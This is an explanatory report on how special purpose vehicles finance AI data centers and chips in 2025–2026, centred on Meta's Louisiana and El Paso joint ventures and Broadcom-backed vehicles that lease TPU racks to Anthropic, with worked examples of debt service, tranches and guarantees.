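# Off-balance-sheet vehicles in AI chip and data-center financing, 2026

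## How a financing vehicle buys equipment and leases it out

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate legal entity that a company or an investment fund sets up to own particular assets and carry the debt that paid for them. In 2025 and 2026, SPVs bought a growing share of AI chips and data centers. The vehicle borrows most of the price, leases the assets to an AI company (the tenant) and repays its lenders from the rent. People call the arrangement "off-balance-sheet" because the vehicle's debt usually stays out of the tenant's accounts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is financing a data center campus in Louisiana this way at a cost of roughly $30 billion. Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, is backing two vehicles with its own credit that lease chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

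The cost of AI data centers explains much of this. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing hardware. Meta's Louisiana campus is planned to have ten times that capacity. Stefan Hepp, in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies made about $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and would roughly double that in 2026. At that pace, they invest more than the cash their businesses generate and need outside money to cover the difference.

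Airlines have long leased aircraft, but leasing AI chips is a recent practice. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* dates it to August 2023, when a group led by Magnetar and Blackstone lent $2.3 billion to a vehicle that held both the chips and the contracts of customers who would pay to use them.

### From equity to rent

An investment fund sets up the vehicle and puts in some equity, which is money that buys ownership with no promise of repayment. Equity holders take the first losses and are paid only after the lenders. In data center deals, the tenant often keeps a minority stake too, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The stake stays small because a tenant that controlled the vehicle would generally have to include the vehicle's debt in its own accounts.

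The vehicle borrows the rest, much of it from private credit, meaning investment funds and insurers that lend outside banks and public bond markets. It can draw the money in stages. Latham (2026), the law firm that advised the investment firm Apollo on the first Broadcom vehicle, describes capital that lenders have committed and the vehicle draws over several years.

Next the vehicle buys chips or pays for a building. Chips can earn rent soon after delivery if a data center is ready to house them. A building takes years to construct, so the vehicle spends the lenders' money long before it collects any rent. In *Sale-Leaseback, Explained*, Sean (2026) expects rent on Meta's two vehicle-financed campuses, in Louisiana and Texas, to start only in 2028 and 2029. Cleary Gottlieb warns in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) that if construction overruns badly enough, the lease and any guarantee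 attached to it may never take effect.

Lenders study the lease most closely because their repayment comes from it. Large technology companies often sign "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so nearly all of the rent can go toward the debt. Contracts for computing as a service are weaker support for a loan. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) points out that a customer may have the right to stop paying if the service falls below an agreed level. The lender therefore takes on the risk that the operator runs the machines badly.

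Once the rent starts, the vehicle pays interest and part of the principal at each due date, and the fund keeps what is left.

### A vehicle with $100 of chips

Suppose that a fund sets up a vehicle to buy $100 of chips. The fund puts in $10 of equity, and the vehicle borrows $90 at 6% a year, which it will repay in five equal annual payments. The payment that exactly clears the loan is

90 × 0.06 / (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $21.4 a year.

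Early payments contain more interest and later ones more principal (figures in dollars, rounded):

| Year | Interest | Principal repaid | Still owed at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 16.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 57.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 17.9 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 19.0 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 20.2 | 0 |

The tenant pays rent of $24 a year. Lenders measure the safety margin by the **debt service coverage ratio**, the cash available to pay the debt divided by the payments due in the same period. Here it is 24 / 21.4, or about 1.12, so the rent could fall by about 11% before the vehicle was unable to make its debt payments. The other $2.6 a year goes to the fund, a return of about 10% a year on $10 of equity even if the chips are worthless at the end. If they sell for $15 after five years, the return exceeds 30% a year. The fund therefore has good reason to put in little equity and borrow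 a lot. Van Nieuwerburgh gives 70 to 80% debt as the usual range for buildings and power infrastructure, and about 90% for Meta's Louisiana campus, the same as in the toy vehicle.

The length of the loan matters at least as much as the interest rate. Chip loans currently run for three to five years, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*. Repaying the same $90 over three years would take $33.7 a year, and rent of $24 would fall well short. A lender who insists on three years instead of five, expecting chips to age quickly, raises the annual payment by more than half.

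The vehicle could borrow the $90 in two layers, $75 at 5.5% and $15 at 8.5%, which still averages 6% at the outset. Each layer is a **tranche**, with its own interest rate and its own place in the order of repayment. The vehicle uses whatever money it has to repay the $75 of senior debt first, so the $15 of junior debt carries a higher rate. A **lien** is a lender's legal claim on an asset that the borrower has pledged. The senior lenders would hold the first lien on the chips and the junior lenders the second lien, which entitles them only to what remains of the sale price after the senior lenders are repaid.

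### When the tenant stops paying

If the tenant defaults after two years, the vehicle has no other income and still owes $57.1. Of that, $47.6 is senior debt and $9.5 is junior, assuming both have been paid down in proportion. The vehicle can look for another tenant, or the lenders can enforce their liens and sell the chips. If the sale brings in $40, the senior lenders take all of it and are still owed $7.6, the junior lenders get nothing, and the fund loses all its equity.

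For the lenders to recover everything they are owed at that point, the chips would have to sell for at least 57% of their original price after two years, or 20% after four. The lenders' safety therefore depends on whether the debt shrinks faster than the chips lose value, and Hepp observes that nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth. A building holds its value longer, but if the vehicle built it to one tenant's specifications, finding another tenant may be hard.

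Whether the lenders can collect the missing $17.1 from anyone else depends on **recourse**, a lender's right to collect from a company beyond the vehicle and its assets. Without recourse to the fund, the lenders cannot collect anything from it beyond the $10 it has already lost. The vehicle may still have a claim on the tenant for unpaid rent, but a tenant that has run out of money will not pay much of it.

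A **guarantee** adds recourse by contract. Someone outside the vehicle, usually a company with strong credit, promises to cover a loss. A backstop is a promise by a third party, such as the chip supplier, to cover payments that the tenant fails to make. A residual value guarantee covers the shortfall if leased assets sell for less than an agreed amount. Meta, the tenant in Louisiana, gave a residual value guarantee. Broadcom, the supplier, provides the guarantee for the chips that Anthropic leases.

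How much a guarantee helps lenders depends on the agreed amount. In the example, a promise to repay the senior lenders in full would pay out $7.6 and leave the junior lenders with nothing. Nvidia, Broadcom's larger rival in AI chips, has promised in its own leasing program that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value, according to Pinsent Masons. That would be $25 in the example, so if the chips sold for $40, Nvidia would owe nothing even though the lenders had lost $17.1.

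Lawyers also design these vehicles to be **bankruptcy-remote**. The vehicle does no business other than owning and leasing its assets, takes on no unrelated debt, and keeps its property separate from everyone else's. If the fund goes bankrupt, its creditors have no direct claim on the chips. The vehicle also keeps ownership if the tenant goes bankrupt, so the tenant's other creditors cannot divide the chips up. This protects the assets from other companies' failures, but a vehicle whose only tenant stops paying rent will still run out of money.

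### Sale and leaseback, or purchase from the supplier

In a sale and leaseback, the owner of an asset sells it to an investor and rents it back under a contract signed at the same time. The asset stays where it is, and the seller receives cash. Sean lists four things for the parties to settle: the price, the rent, the length of the lease and the value of the asset when the lease ends. Amazon has discussed a deal of this kind for about $8 billion of Nvidia chips. Meta's Louisiana deal is close to a sale and leaseback. According to the company's announcement (Meta, 2025), Meta put land and part-built assets into a joint venture, received about $3 billion from it, and will lease the finished campus.

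The Broadcom vehicles buy new chips from the supplier and lease them to Anthropic, which never owned them and gets no cash from the transaction. Press accounts tend to describe both this arrangement and a sale-leaseback as leasing "back". Hepp, for example, writes that the money in the first Broadcom vehicle went to buy the chips "and lease them back", though the vehicle did not buy them from Anthropic.

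The loose wording matters most if the tenant goes bankrupt. After a sale and leaseback, a court can examine whether the sale was genuine. If the court decides that it was really a loan secured by the asset, the asset can return to the pool for all of the tenant's creditors, according to the Compute Law Blog, and the vehicle no longer keeps it separate for the lenders. When the vehicle buys from the supplier, there is no earlier sale by the tenant to undo, although a court might still examine whether the lease is really a loan. A sale and leaseback also raises money for the tenant, whereas a direct purchase pays the supplier for its chips, which gives the supplier a motive to guarantee the debt.

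### What each side gets

Leasing lets a tenant pay rent over several years instead of making one enormous payment. Large technology companies can also keep most of the debt out of the ratios that rating agencies watch, but they pay extra for this. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the debt on Meta's campus carries an interest rate at least one percentage point above what Meta would have paid on its own bonds, and Meta pays the difference through its rent. AI labs, by contrast, lease because they need help getting credit. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not support financing on this scale by themselves, so they in effect rented the creditworthiness of the big cloud companies. Three months later, Anthropic had its own vehicle, with Broadcom's credit supporting the senior debt.

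A vehicle lets a supplier sell to a customer who cannot pay up front, because the order is fully funded. Broadcom's program with Apollo and Blackstone is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, according to Apollo (2026), and the first vehicle covers little more than one gigawatt. Competition also gives suppliers a reason to use vehicles, since Nvidia already uses its financial strength to help customers buy its chips. But a supplier that gives a guarantee to win these sales remains exposed to its customer, and to the value of its own chips, for years after delivery.

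Lenders get contracted income, a claim on physical assets and, where there is a guarantee, a second company to collect from. They want rent that lasts at least as long as the loan, while a tenant in a fast-changing field wants to be free to leave. Van Nieuwerburgh reads the Louisiana deal as a compromise in which Meta took short leases that it can decline to renew, and gave a guarantee that restores most of what the lenders would have had from a long lease.

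### Four dates

- **21 October 2025.** Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl announce the joint venture that will own the Louisiana campus, with about $27 billion of development costs. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20%. A separate vehicle that Blue Owl created issued the bonds.
- **9 June 2026.** Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announce the first Broadcom vehicle, a $35 billion transaction for chips that Anthropic will lease.
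- **1 October 2026.** Reuters, in a story published as KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that Broadcom has agreed to lend to Anthropic itself. Anthropic would owe this money directly, and the debt could convert into Anthropic shares.
- **26 October 2026.** Three banks and Blackstone announce the second Broadcom vehicle, worth $63 billion, in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). It will buy chips and networking equipment for lease to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.

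## The tenant's guarantee: Meta's Louisiana data center

Meta began building its Louisiana campus, called Hyperion, in December 2024 and owned the whole project until it sold 80% to Blue Owl's funds in October 2025. The funds borrowed most of the money for their share through a vehicle named Beignet Investor, which issued $27.3 billion of bonds. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists this as the largest single investment-grade bond issue ever in the United States. (Investment grade is the upper part of the rating scale, where agencies consider default unlikely.) The bonds pay 6.58% a year, and Beignet has to repay them gradually by 2049. S&P, the only agency to rate them, gave them an A+, one notch below its rating of Meta.

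Published accounts differ on Beignet's place in the ownership structure. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the name to the joint venture between Meta and Blue Owl. But Meta announced that debt would fund part of Blue Owl's contribution, and S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) describes Beignet as borrowing to finance "its partnership with Meta". Both statements fit better if Beignet is Blue Owl's vehicle and holds the 80% stake in a venture that owns the campus. Lenders would then have a claim on a share of the venture rather than directly on the buildings. When S&P rated the bonds for a near-copy of the deal in El Paso, Texas, it placed them one notch below Meta because of "the absence of a direct asset pledge", according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026).

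Blue Owl's funds put about $7 billion of cash into the venture at the start. For that to buy an 80% stake, the land and part-built assets that Meta contributed must have been valued at about $4.75 billion, leaving Meta with a 20% stake worth $1.75 billion after its $3 billion payout. That is close to the $1.83 billion Meta reported for the stake in its accounts at the end of 2025.

The often-quoted $30 billion is the money Beignet raised, made up of $27.3 billion of debt and about $3.1 billion of equity. Blue Owl's funds need less than that for construction: $21.6 billion, or 80% of the $27 billion development cost. Interest probably accounts for most of the difference. Beignet owes about $1.8 billion of interest a year, or about $6.5 billion by the middle of 2029, before the campus brings in any rent.

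### Buildings and power, without the chips

According to Meta's announcement, the $27 billion pays for "the buildings and long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure" at the campus. Kirkland & Ellis, Blue Owl's law firm, gives essentially the same list in *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025). Neither list includes chips, though popular accounts sometimes say the venture buys them.

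The sum is also close to the estimated cost of a campus without chips. Van Nieuwerburgh uses benchmark costs of about $11 million per megawatt for a data center and $2 million per megawatt for its power infrastructure. S&P gives Hyperion's capacity as 2,064 megawatts, which puts the total at $26.8 billion. His benchmark for computing equipment is $28 million per megawatt, which would add about $58 billion, nearly twice what Beignet raised.

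Meta therefore has to pay for the chips separately, and it can presumably take them if it leaves. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the big technology companies mostly buy computing equipment with their own money, while outside lenders finance the real estate.

Beignet's lenders financed buildings, so the aging of chips affects them less directly than it would affect lenders to a vehicle that owned chips. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) misses this distinction when it objects that the Louisiana and El Paso bonds set 25-year debt against assets that last about five years. That mismatch would be a serious problem if the vehicle owned the chips. Aging chips still matter to Beignet's lenders because Meta may let a lease lapse at about the time it would have to replace the machines inside, and newer machines may need more power and cooling than an old building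 can supply.

The venture also covers only part of Hyperion. In July 2026 Meta announced that it would expand the campus to 5 gigawatts, at an estimated cost of more than $50 billion, and Quartz (2026) reports that Meta alone owns the expansion. Meta will then both own and rent space on the same campus. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that companies with too little work for their computers may vacate leased buildings before the ones they own, so Beignet's lenders have reason to watch the expansion closely.

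### Rent, four years at a time

Meta will be the only tenant. Its leases start in 2029. *Study*, a summary of the financing by an investor, findvalue23, gives the date as 1 June. The leases can run for five consecutive four-year terms, until the bonds mature in 2049.

Meta is firmly committed only to the first of the five lease terms. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta has committed to all five, but also that it can leave at each renewal date. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta (2026) discloses an initial lease commitment of $12.31 billion, about $3.1 billion a year, with options to renew for up to 20 years in all. Each property has its own lease, so Meta can keep some buildings and give up others.

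Four years is short for a lease of this kind; Bisnow puts the usual minimum at ten. The term suits Meta because it roughly matches the life of one generation of computing equipment. But it is a problem for lenders, because the rent Meta has committed to pay is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, even before interest.

Lenders also have to wait more than three years for the first rent, while Meta manages the construction. Van Nieuwerburgh states that Meta bears all the risk of cost overruns and delays. findvalue23's summary gives slightly narrower terms, under which Meta covers costs beyond 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the venture's owners would presumably share the first $1.35 billion of any overrun. If the buildings are late, Meta still has to pay the full rent from the agreed date and gets credits later. These terms largely address a concern Cleary Gottlieb raised about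 data center deals in general, that a bad enough overrun could stop the lease from ever taking effect.

### What Meta owes if it leaves

The residual value guarantee protects lenders if Meta leaves before Beignet has repaid the bonds. When Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, the venture offers the property for sale. If the property is worth less than a threshold fixed in the contract, Meta pays the venture the difference:

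payment = max(0, threshold − value of the property).

The thresholds for all the properties add up to about $28 billion at the start, slightly more than Beignet's total debt, and they fall over time. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the parties sized them so that the bonds can be paid off. Each building's threshold is also the most Meta would owe for it, even if the building turned out to be worthless.

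The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, roughly from 2029 to 2045. Meta's four renewal decisions, for 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045, all fall within that period. If Meta renews in 2045, it owes rent until the bonds mature, so lenders no longer need the guarantee.

An exit in 2037 shows how the pieces fit together. If Beignet repaid its debt in equal annual payments from 2029, it would still owe about $24 billion in 2033, $20 billion in 2037, $15 billion in 2041 and $9 billion in 2045. Suppose that by 2037 the thresholds have fallen to $21 billion in total and Meta gives up the whole campus. Suppose also, for simplicity, that lenders have first call on all the money. The outcome then depends on what the campus is worth (illustrative figures, in billions of dollars):

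| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Left for the owners | Lenders' loss without the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 13 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 15 |

If the campus is worth $13 billion, Meta pays $8 billion and the lenders are repaid in full. Meta owes the shortfall on each property separately, which also helps the lenders. For example, two buildings might each have a threshold of $3 billion, with one worth $4 billion and the other $1 billion. If Meta gave up both, it would owe $2 billion on the second, even though their combined value is only $1 billion below their combined threshold.

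Two details of the guarantee could still cost lenders money. Meta has to pay only if "certain other conditions" are met, which it does not specify in its quarterly report. Meta also describes the shortfall as the gap between the threshold and the property's fair value, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh measures it from the sale price. If the guarantee uses fair value and a hurried sale brings less than that, Meta's payment will not cover the whole loss.

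The bondholders formally have no recourse to Meta. But the venture can claim rent, construction overruns and guarantee payments from Meta, and much of that money is meant to reach the bondholders. Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion, well above the vehicle's entire debt. This worst-case figure adds up the full guarantee, the first four years' rent, Meta's stake in the venture and the construction money Meta has yet to contribute. Meta considers a guarantee payment improbable and has recorded no liability for one.

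Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits Meta's guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders for the loan. The Information reports that S&P's analysts thought the deal itself fairly risky and that Meta's backing lowered that risk. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing, places Hyperion among the deals in which the bond's rating tracks the tenant's credit. When S&P later changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet.

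Meta could easily afford to pay now. It earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times the $8 billion in the example. But lenders need Meta to be able to pay in 2037 or 2041, and probably in a bad year for AI, because that is when the buildings would be worth least.

### How much freedom the short leases give Meta

Meta says it chose the structure for flexibility. The DESK reports that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in 2026 that such partnerships let the company "evaluate every four years what our ongoing compute needs are". If Van Nieuwerburgh is right that the guarantee restores most of the commitment of a long lease, Meta has much less flexibility than the short leases suggest.

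The 2037 exit gives a way to compare the two views. If Meta had instead signed an ordinary 20-year lease with the right to sublet, it would owe 12 more years of rent in 2037. The part of that rent that repays the debt, discounted to 2037 at the bonds' interest rate, would be worth $20 billion, because that is what Beignet would still owe. If other companies would pay rent worth only $13 billion for the same space, Meta would lose $7 billion by moving out. It would lose $8 billion under the guarantee, so it bears the fall in the campus's value either way.

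Van Nieuwerburgh also describes the guarantee as a bundle of put options, which are rights to sell something at a fixed price. Once Meta leaves, the venture can count on getting the threshold price for each building, whatever buyers offer, although it does not sell the buildings to Meta.

Unlike the holder of a long lease, Meta can leave one building and keep another, and it does not have to find subtenants or deal with them for years. But it would have to pay its $8 billion soon after leaving, while the holder of a long lease would spread the loss over 12 years. If rents had risen, the holder of a long lease could also sublet at a profit. Under Hyperion's terms, most of that gain would go to Blue Owl's funds.

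The right to leave is most valuable to Meta if its own need for computing shrinks while other companies' needs grow, perhaps because its AI products fail and a competitor's succeed. Meta can then hand back the buildings at little or no cost. If demand for computing falls everywhere, Meta will want to leave when leaving is most expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh therefore seems to be right about the money, though Li is right that every four years Meta can choose to stop using a building.

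But a company that owns its data centers can also stop using them or sell them, without waiting for a renewal date. Li herself said that owning gives Meta more efficiency and control over the long term. Flexibility alone is therefore a weak explanation for paying extra to rent.

### What the arrangement costs

Beignet's borrowing cost is at least one percentage point higher than Meta's own. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in his paper that this gap adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the bonds. In the accompanying slides, he puts the gap at 1.2 points and the extra interest at $5.7 billion. A 1.2-point gap on $27.3 billion adds about $330 million in the first year, which Meta pays through its rent.

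Meta had other lenders, and sold about $30 billion of its own bonds in the same month. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that it paid more to keep the campus and its debt off its balance sheet. In his view, investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company and might value it less generously if it came to look like an owner of infrastructure. Even a small fall in the share price would cost shareholders far more than $5 billion. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how far the share price would have fallen, and the same investors can read about the guarantee in Meta's filings.

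The bonds' price after the sale suggests that Meta may have overpaid. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, it soon rose from 100 to 110, which lowered the yield for new buyers to 5.68%, though Beignet still pays 6.58%. If Meta's own borrowing costs had not changed, the gap between those costs and the bonds' yield had shrunk from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.3. On this reading, much of the original premium rewarded the first buyers for taking on an unfamiliar deal. Pimco, the largest of them, made about $2 billion on paper or in cash and later sold around half of its holding. Some premium would probably have remained because the bonds are harder to trade than Meta's own. Only certain investors may buy them, the main bond indices leave them out, and Beignet does not have to file annual financial reports with the US securities regulator.

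The vehicle has little cash to spare after debt payments. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, calls its debt service coverage ratio of 1.12 "wafer-thin", citing a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper for the figure. The ratio is the same as in the earlier example with $100 of chips. The thin margin matters less while Meta is the tenant, because Meta owes a contractual rent and is very likely to pay it. If Meta left and a new tenant negotiated a rent that cut the cash available for debt payments by more than about 11%, Beignet would fall short, unless a guarantee payment had already reduced the debt.

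### The El Paso vehicle

Meta repeated the structure nine months later, with BlackRock in Blue Owl's place. On 28 July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a venture to build a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso for about $14 billion, again covering buildings, power, cooling and connectivity. BlackRock's funds own 80% and Meta 20%. The leases run for four years with four options to extend, and the guarantee again covers 16 years. As in Louisiana, its thresholds start slightly above the debt, at about $13 billion compared with $12.5 billion. A vehicle called Sopaipilla issued the bonds. S&P gave them a preliminary A+, and Fitch, another rating agency, expected to rate them AA-. Even so, the money was harder to raise. A few days before the announcement, Capacity reported that investors wanted yields above 7%, although Meta's own credit had not worsened. It linked the increase to the amount of AI debt that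 companies were trying to sell at once, and to investors' wish for more protection against project-specific risks. Capacity also describes Meta's private partners as carrying the residual value risk, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's $13 billion guarantee. The money most exposed if the campus loses value is the roughly $1.3 billion of equity that BlackRock's side was due to put in.

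## The supplier's guarantee: the vehicles that lease chips to Anthropic

Meta's lenders depend on Meta for both the rent and the guarantee, which they accept because Meta earns so much. Anthropic could not offer the same assurance. Its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and its very fast growth gave lenders little evidence of how it would cope with a bad year. Yet in June 2026 a vehicle borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic, and most of that debt was investment grade. Lenders accepted these terms because Broadcom promised to cover most of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying rent.

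### The June vehicle

The vehicle was the first deal under Broadcom's program with Apollo and Blackstone, called the AI XPV Platform. (Broadcom calls the AI chips it designs for particular customers XPUs.) Apollo names OpenAI as another intended customer. The platform is a framework for many such deals, though Epoch AI uses its name for the vehicle itself.

The chips are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The vehicle buys them in racks, the cabinets that hold a data center's computers, and leases the racks to Anthropic for five years. Quartz reports that Apollo's Atlas SP unit set up the vehicle, which sold three kinds of notes:

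| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The companies announced a $35 billion transaction, which leaves less than $1 billion for equity even after allowing for rounding. That is under 3% of the total, compared with about 10% in Meta's Louisiana deal. The B notes therefore replace much of the equity that such a deal would usually have.

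Broadcom describes the deal in one paragraph of its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 3 May. On 8 June it arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy the racks, along with the related leases to a customer. Broadcom does not name Apollo or Anthropic there, but the date and the amounts match. The wording suggests that the purchase and lease contracts already existed and that the vehicle took them over.

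Epoch AI expects the vehicle to draw the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive. It expects about $24 billion to be paid out by summer 2027. Borrowing in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

If the rent repays all the notes in equal annual payments over five years, it must total about $8.2 billion a year once every rack is in place. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. By May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion, and the rent looked far more affordable.

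### Broadcom's backstop

Broadcom guarantees Anthropic's lease obligations up to $29 billion. The amount at risk rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and either step reduces its maximum exposure.

Broadcom must pay whatever the vehicle still owes the A1 and A2 holders after a sale of the racks, under a contract that Quartz calls a residual value support agreement. A default on the rent triggers the guarantee, as with an ordinary backstop, but the amount Broadcom owes depends partly on the racks' sale price, as with a residual value guarantee.

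Those notes add up to $30 billion, $1 billion more than the maximum of $29 billion, probably because deliveries are staged and the vehicle would repay part of the earlier draws before making the last one. If it drew the $30 billion in 16 equal monthly amounts at 5.75% interest, and repaid each amount in level monthly payments over the next five years, the senior debt would peak at about $27 billion. It would fall to about $17 billion three years after the first draw and $4 billion after five. Actual repayments may start more slowly, which would bring the peak closer to $29 billion.

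The right to take over the lease may be worth more to Broadcom than to a lender. An investment fund that seized racks of TPUs would have to find someone able to use them, while Broadcom could at least approach Google, which it already supplies with TPUs. Broadcom disclosed in April 2026 that its long-term agreement with Google covers future generations of the chip.

If Broadcom took over the lease and paid the full rent, the B holders would presumably be paid too, even though Broadcom has promised them nothing. But Broadcom would have little reason to do this unless it could use the racks itself or find a customer willing to pay nearly as much as Anthropic.

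### From a young company's rent to investment-grade debt

The backstop let the senior notes get investment-grade ratings, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. The senior lenders lose money only if Anthropic defaults, the racks sell for too little and Broadcom fails to pay.

Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-ten chance of defaulting during the lease, and Broadcom has a one-in-100 chance of being unable to pay. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in 1,000. But they are related, because an AI slump that ruined Anthropic would also hurt Broadcom's sales. If Broadcom's chance of being unable to pay rose to one in 20 whenever Anthropic defaulted, the chance of both would be one in 200.

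The chance that Anthropic and Broadcom both fail cannot exceed the chance that Broadcom fails, however closely their fortunes are linked. The senior notes can therefore be about as safe as Broadcom's own debt even if Anthropic is a weak credit, provided the backstop covers everything the vehicle owes on the notes and has no conditions that let Broadcom avoid paying.

A2 holders accepted an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B holders did. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 holders are also repaid before B holders. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million in the first full year. Anthropic presumably gets much of the benefit through lower rent.

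But that bound holds only if the rest of the deal stays the same. Without Broadcom's backstop, the vehicle would have had to find lenders for all $34.5 billion, backed only by Anthropic's rent and the racks. Investors who lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% might have demanded a higher rate on the rest or refused to lend it. The backstop may therefore have been worth more than the gap in rates suggests.

Epoch AI also takes the B notes as evidence that investors will lend against Anthropic's own promise to pay, though they did so for only 13% of the debt. Apollo and Blackstone were still offering this deal to investors in May, when Anthropic's annualized revenue had already risen fivefold, although Epoch AI presents the financing as a test of lenders' confidence before that jump.

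### Why Broadcom takes the risk

Broadcom sells more chips this way, and it earns a large profit on them. In the quarter to 3 May, its semiconductor business made about 62 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales, before company-wide costs such as stock-based pay. Racks probably earn less per dollar, because they contain parts that Broadcom buys from others. Even so, the profit from the sale offsets some of the expected cost of the guarantee. An outside insurer would make no profit on the chips, so it would have to charge a fee for the same guarantee.

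By 3 May, Broadcom had also agreed to $128 billion of binding purchases, primarily of inventory, nearly all of which fall in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. These purchases are for all its customers, not just Anthropic. But having committed to buy so much, Broadcom needs customers who can pay, and a guarantee requires no cash from it at the outset.

Broadcom could probably afford to honor the June backstop. In the quarter to 2 August, Broadcom (2026) generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending). Covering the full $29 billion would take a little more than two such quarters. But Broadcom had $66.7 billion of its own debt in May, and it warns investors that backstops could lead it to seek new financing, which it might not get on acceptable terms.

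Broadcom would find it much harder to support the platform's full target of 20 gigawatts, which would cost about $700 billion at the June vehicle's price per gigawatt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, its guarantees would total nearly $600 billion, more than ten years of free cash flow at the August rate. Some guarantees would shrink before others began, so it would never owe the whole sum at once. Still, Broadcom will probably have to support a smaller share of later deals, and Moody's has already warned about several large deals in quick succession.

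### The October vehicle

The second vehicle is nearly twice as large, at $63 billion. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, and Blackstone has committed to provide part of the second-lien debt. Apollo, which led the June deal, is not among the lead lenders. In their joint statement, Broadcom and the lenders describe the transaction as part of a computing agreement that Broadcom had already announced, and do not mention the AI XPV Platform.

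They also do not say how much of the debt is first lien. Two people familiar with the matter put it at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to a Reuters story published by KSL as *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, gives the Journal's figures as about $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, half of it from Blackstone. These total $60 billion, and the remaining $3 billion may be equity or a result of rounding.

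| | June vehicle | October vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Debt with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | about $42–43.5 billion |
| Debt without it | $4.5 billion | about $18–19.5 billion |
| Supported share of the debt | 87% | about 70% |
| First deliveries | mid-2026 | 2027 |

On 1 October, KSL reported a Broadcom loan of up to $42 billion to Anthropic itself. That loan is a separate contract, and its size happens to match the Journal's figure for the senior debt.

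The joint statement describes Broadcom's promise as "residual value support" for an amount equal to the first-lien debt. Broadcom disclosed more in a filing dated 27 October. According to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), it filed under a heading that US regulators use for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations. As 董 relays from Bloomberg, the most Broadcom could owe if Anthropic defaults is

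max(0, 72.5% × outstanding lease amount − disposal value of the racks).

If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding on the lease, Broadcom's guarantee would cover the first $29 billion. Broadcom would owe $9 billion if the racks sold for $20 billion, and nothing if they sold for $29 billion or more. It considers having to pay unlikely.

The formula fits the joint statement if the lease amount starts at about $60 billion, because 72.5% of that is $43.5 billion, the first-lien figure that Reuters reported. The match may not last, because the support depends on what Anthropic still owes under the lease, not on what the vehicle still owes its lenders. If the first-lien debt shrinks more slowly than the lease amount, the support will eventually cover only part of it.

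### Whether the banks hesitated

Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, presented the October deal as proof that capital is available for AI computing. But the Journal, as 董 relays it, reported that some of the banks considered leaving the deal in the weeks before the announcement, because interest rates and the risks in the AI market had risen and they thought the pay was too low. It also reported that Tan spent the last weekend negotiating with bank executives and kept the banks in by agreeing to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses.

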